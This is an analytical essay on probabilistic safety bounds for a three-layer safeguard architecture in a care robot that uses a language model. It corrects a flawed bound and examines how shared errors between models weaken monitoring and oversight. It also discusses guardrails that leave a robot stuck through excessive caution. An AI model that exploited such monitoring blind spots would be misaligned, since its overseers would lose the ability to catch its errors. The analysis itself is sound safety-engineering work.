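Suppose the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees on 99%, 98% and 97% of trips. They fail on 1%, 2% and 3%. In the worst case these failures never overlap, so something goes wrong on 6% of trips. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the whole system is safe:

P(safe) ≥ 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2 = 0.94

The bound depends only on each layer's overall success rate, or marginal probability. In the best case, the other layers fail only on trips where the functional layer also fails, and the system is safe on 97% of trips. Knowing more about how the failures overlap can therefore raise the bound by at most three percentage points.

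The chain rule gives an exact answer. Write U, O and F for the events that the three layers keep their guarantees, and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

Suppose the 98% and 97% are now conditional rates, measured only on trips where the layers above kept their guarantees. Of 10,000 trips, 9,900 have a sound plan. On 98% of those, or 9,702, the robot also stays inside its ODD. On 97% of those, or about 9,411, the motion is safe too. The system is therefore safe on 94.1% of trips.

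The chain rule doesn't assume that the layers are independent, although independent layers would give the same product. It also suits contracts, because a contract guarantees nothing about a layer whose assumption has failed. The marginal bound, by contrast, requires success rates over all trips, including those where the contract was void.

### The care robot's numbers

In an appendix, Bensalem and colleagues give the three layers marginal probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. They assume that screening out bad plans helps the lower layers, so they use higher conditional probabilities of 0.94 for the operational layer and 0.96 for the functional layer. They also assume that each pair of layers fails together on 2% of trips and that all three fail together on 0.4%.

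| Calculation | P(safe) |
|---|---|
| Marginal bound (B1) | at least 0.770 |
| Product, if the layers were independent | 0.787 |
| Marginal bound plus all three pairwise terms (B2) | "at least" 0.830 |
| Full count of the overlaps (B3) | exactly 0.826 |
| Chain rule (B4) | exactly 0.857 |

B3 and B4 are exact formulas for the same probability, so they give different answers only because their inputs contradict each other. If the user and operational layers fail together on 2% of trips, they succeed together on 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 + 0.02 = 87%. The operational layer then succeeds on 0.87/0.95 = 91.6% of the trips with a sound plan, not 94%. With consistent inputs, the chain rule also gives 0.826, and the benefit of screening plans first is about four percentage points, not the seven the paper reports.

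The inputs are illustrative, and some have little to do with care robots. For instance, the 0.90 for the operational layer draws on a finding that language models failed to recognise about 12% of requests outside their assigned topic. Recognising such requests is a different skill from judging whether a corridor is too dark. Even if the numbers were right, 0.826 would mean that a robot making 20 trips a day broke at least one guarantee on three or four of them.

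The paper also argues that strengthening one layer can't make up for a weakness in another. This holds in its example, where the operational layer drops to 0.75. Raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings the marginal bound only to 0.73, below the original 0.77. The system can never be safer than its weakest layer. Small losses can be offset, however. If the operational layer drops from 0.90 to 0.88, raising the user layer from 0.95 to 0.97 restores the bound.

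### Why B2 is not a lower bound

In the table, B2 is higher than the exact value of 0.826, so it can't be a lower bound. The error is in the formula:

P(safe) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2 + (all three pairwise co-failure probabilities)

If all three layers fail on a trip, the marginal bound subtracts that trip three times, once for each layer. B2 then adds it back three times, once for each pair of layers, and so doesn't count it as a failure. B2 therefore exceeds the true probability by exactly the chance that all three layers fail together, which is 0.004 in the example.

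The error can be much larger. Suppose the layers only ever fail together, on 10% of trips. Each layer then succeeds on 90% of trips, so B2 gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3 = 1.0, or certain safety, when the true probability is 0.9.

The correct inequalities are standard. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2021) lists them for collisions at different moments of a robot's path. Subtracting all the pairwise terms from the sum of the failure probabilities gives a lower bound on the chance of failure, and so an upper bound on safety. To get a lower bound on safety, one can subtract the three failure probabilities from 1, choose a single layer, and add back only the two pairwise terms that involve it. A trip on which all three layers fail is then subtracted three times and added back twice, so it correctly counts once.

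With three layers, the best choice is to add the two largest pairwise terms. This gives 0.77 + 0.04 = 0.81 for the care robot, which is below the exact 0.826. In the extreme example it gives 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is the true value. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) attributes this bound to Kounias in 1968.

The pairwise terms can be worth measuring. On 100 simulated robot paths, Patil and Tanaka found that Kounias's bound was off by 13 percentage points on average, compared with 41 points for adding up the failure probabilities.

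### When layers share a language model

If each layer's own failure rate stays fixed, more overlap between failures means fewer trips with any failure, so P(safe) goes up. The risk that Bensalem and colleagues calculate therefore falls, although they warn that a higher rate of shared failures makes B2 look better while the real risk increases.

The bounds count a trip as unsafe if any layer breaks its guarantee, even if another layer prevents the harm. For example, if the operational layer wrongly lets the robot into a dark corridor but the functional layer stops it before it hits anyone, the trip still counts as unsafe. Shared failures are dangerous for hazards that any of the layers could stop, because what matters then is how often all the layers fail at once. With the example's failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, independent layers would all fail on 0.04% of trips, or one in 2,500. The paper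 assumes 0.4%, which is ten times as high. If every user-layer failure came with failures of the other two, the rate would be 5%, or one trip in 20.

A shared language model makes such overlap more likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using two different models, or waiting for better ones, may therefore help less than expected.

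Shared errors are also hard to notice. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studies pairs of models that judge a claim and its opposite. If both models accept "Room 15 is open to the robot" and "Room 15 is closed to the robot", at least one answer is wrong, and a program can detect this without knowing which. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the program finds no error. These studies tested models on questions and claims, not in robots, but two layers that check the same plan are in a similar position.

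Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models in different layers, and basing the functional layer's filter on a model of the robot's motion that shares nothing with those models. The motion model seems the more promising option, because a language model's misreading of an instruction can't affect a laser scanner or a braking formula. But a collision filter can't correct the misreading, so if the user layer sends the robot to the wrong resident, the robot will avoid collisions and still deliver the water to the wrong room.

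### Are three layers necessary?

The paper's strongest claim is that any adequate design needs at least three separately certified layers, because each kind of safety depends on different information. But by the paper's own definitions, the operational layer has all the user layer's information plus sensor data, and the functional layer has all of that plus the robot's motion. A monitor in the functional layer could therefore evaluate all three kinds of safety.

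The claim really depends on three further requirements, which the paper's appendix calls desiderata:

- A program must approve the plan's intent before execution, using only information from before any observation of the world.
- The check of operating conditions must use real sensor data, not a guess or a worst-case assumption.
- The check of the motion must happen while the robot moves.

The first requirement exists because a robot often can't undo a physical action. This is a good reason to check a plan before the robot moves, but not to check it before the robot observes the scene. Before the robot acts, RoboGuard checks a plan against rules and a map together, and SafeGate considers the command and the scene together. The objection to a joint check in the paper's proof is that an unauthorised plan may already have started by the time the check finishes, but this can't happen if the robot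 waits for the result.

Using a sensor can sometimes do harm, as with a camera in a bathroom, and then it makes sense to check beforehand. The robot may also have to drive somewhere before it can see what is happening there, since it can't see into Room 15 from its charger. But this is a reason to repeat the check at each door, which a single component could do.

The proof also requires the operational and functional layers to stay separate, because the controller needs a fixed result from the ODD check. Yet the proposed design keeps checking the ODD during execution and issues new limits when the furniture has moved. Amazon's planned supervisor combines the two layers' jobs by monitoring both unfamiliar inputs and the distance to people.

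Bensalem and colleagues anticipate such counterexamples. They argue that a single component that runs all three checks in sequence is really a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries. This makes their claim almost impossible to refute, because any successful two-layer design would count as having three layers. A more modest claim is convincing: a robot needs all three kinds of check, and engineers can test them separately only if the boundaries are explicit.

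### Replies to four objections

One alternative is to train the model itself to be safe. Bensalem and colleagues consider training and contracts complementary, because learning works better for complicated perception and contracts allow certification. They doubt that training alone could meet certification requirements, but leave the question open.

Others would prefer guarantees that always hold to probabilistic ones. The paper agrees where these are achievable, but argues that they aren't for the whole system, because a language model may write a different plan each time and sensors are noisy. This is reasonable, but individual parts can still have firm guarantees. For example, a speed limiter can cap every command.

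A third concern is that the checks cause delay. The proposed solution is to limit the approach to robots whose planning takes longer than the checks, and to run some checks in parallel. Nobody has measured the delay, which matters most for the operational layer because it has to re-evaluate its result while the robot is moving.

Finally, a system could be safe by refusing to do anything. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture doesn't cover how well the robot does its job. They cite one system for software agents that blocked nearly all attacks while completing nearly as many tasks. That result is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about robots.

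### Estimating the probabilities

The bounds are reliable only if the probabilities used to calculate them are. If trips were independent, an engineer could use the formula from the warehouse study and would need 299, 149 and 99 trips without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the three layers succeed at least 99%, 98% and 97% of the time, respectively. Each result would have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that all three are right could be as low as 85%. Raising that to 95% would take 408, 203 and 135 trips without a failure.

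However, the trips are not independent. Each step of a language model's plan depends on what came before, and all the trips in one afternoon share the same lighting, staff and residents. If the robot makes 30 trips on each of ten afternoons, and its failures mostly come from conditions that last all afternoon, the 300 trips may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones.

The paper reviews statistical methods that tolerate some dependence, including versions of conformal prediction for changing conditions. None of them yet handles dependent steps, several layers and shared failures at once. Bensalem and colleagues therefore describe the bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates usable today. Somebody must also decide whether each layer kept its guarantee. For the operational layer, this means knowing the true state of the building, not just the robot's estimate.

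Engineers who replace the language model must estimate the probabilities again. In *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, Schuler plans a tool, not yet built, to limit such retesting. His "seam contracts" would apply wherever a learned component passes its output to an ordinary program. They would record the model's version, the age of the data and the rules in force, so that engineers could trace which checks a change affects. He concedes that a new model may produce output in the same format but with different errors, which could require wider testing.

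### Guarantees that weaken gradually

Suppose engineers certified the robot for corridors with at least 50 lux of light, and a failed bulb leaves only 45. An ordinary contract then no longer applies, although the robot probably still works almost as well.

Bensalem and colleagues propose "robust contracts", in which violating an assumption by ε weakens the guarantee by at most an amount proportional to ε. If each missing lux reduced clearance by at most 1 cm, a robot guaranteed to keep 0.40 m of clearance at 50 lux would be guaranteed to keep 0.35 m at 45 lux.

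This requires measuring the size of a breach. Light and distance have natural units, but instructions do not. "Give water to the residents" and "give water to the residents who can swallow safely" differ by only a few words, yet confusing them could kill a resident. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a suitable measure for the meaning of plans.

Physical systems don't always degrade in proportion to how far an assumption is violated. A camera may detect people almost perfectly down to 30 lux and then miss them entirely. A proportional guarantee would then be false below 30 lux, where the robot needs it. Robust contracts also wouldn't remove the need for a monitor that detects when the robot has left its ODD.

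A simpler option is to certify several levels of operation in advance, such as 0.8 m/s above 50 lux, 0.3 m/s between 35 and 50 lux, and no driving below 35 lux. Each level is an ordinary contract, and the operational layer can already lower the robot's speed, restrict its permitted actions or shorten the time until its next checkpoint. Research on self-driving cars is moving in a similar direction. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that a vehicle with a fault should not be classed as simply working or not working, because continuing to drive with limits requires different abilities from stopping safely.

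### Modular guardrails

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also argues that one safeguard is not enough, but divides the problem by type of harm. Action safety covers physical limits such as collisions and force. Decision safety covers actions that are inappropriate in context, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety covers whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy. The three-layer proposal has no equivalent of human-centred safety. This matters in a care home, where a robot could frighten residents without touching them.

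The design has a monitoring layer that assesses risk and two gates that act on its assessments. A decision gate approves or rejects plans, and an action gate corrects motor commands. The design has no assume-guarantee contracts or probability bounds, so it avoids the errors above but gives an engineer nothing to calculate.

It handles excessive caution more carefully. In the three-layer design, the robot obeys the strictest limit from every layer, which can leave it with no permitted action. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing still, holding the pan. In their design, the decision gate checks whether the action gate can keep the child at a greater distance, say 1.0 m instead of the usual 0.3 m. If so, the robot slows down, goes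 around the child and puts the pan somewhere further away. The example is hypothetical, and they have not tested it.

Kim and colleagues also want the guardrail to share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. They admit this is hard when the guardrail uses a large model of its own, since models from different companies often learn from the same data.

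Vision-language-action models produce no plan, which is a problem for both proposals. In Kim and colleagues' design, such a model bypasses the decision gate, and the action gate becomes the main safeguard. If the care home's robot used such a model, the user layer would have only the caregiver's instruction to check.
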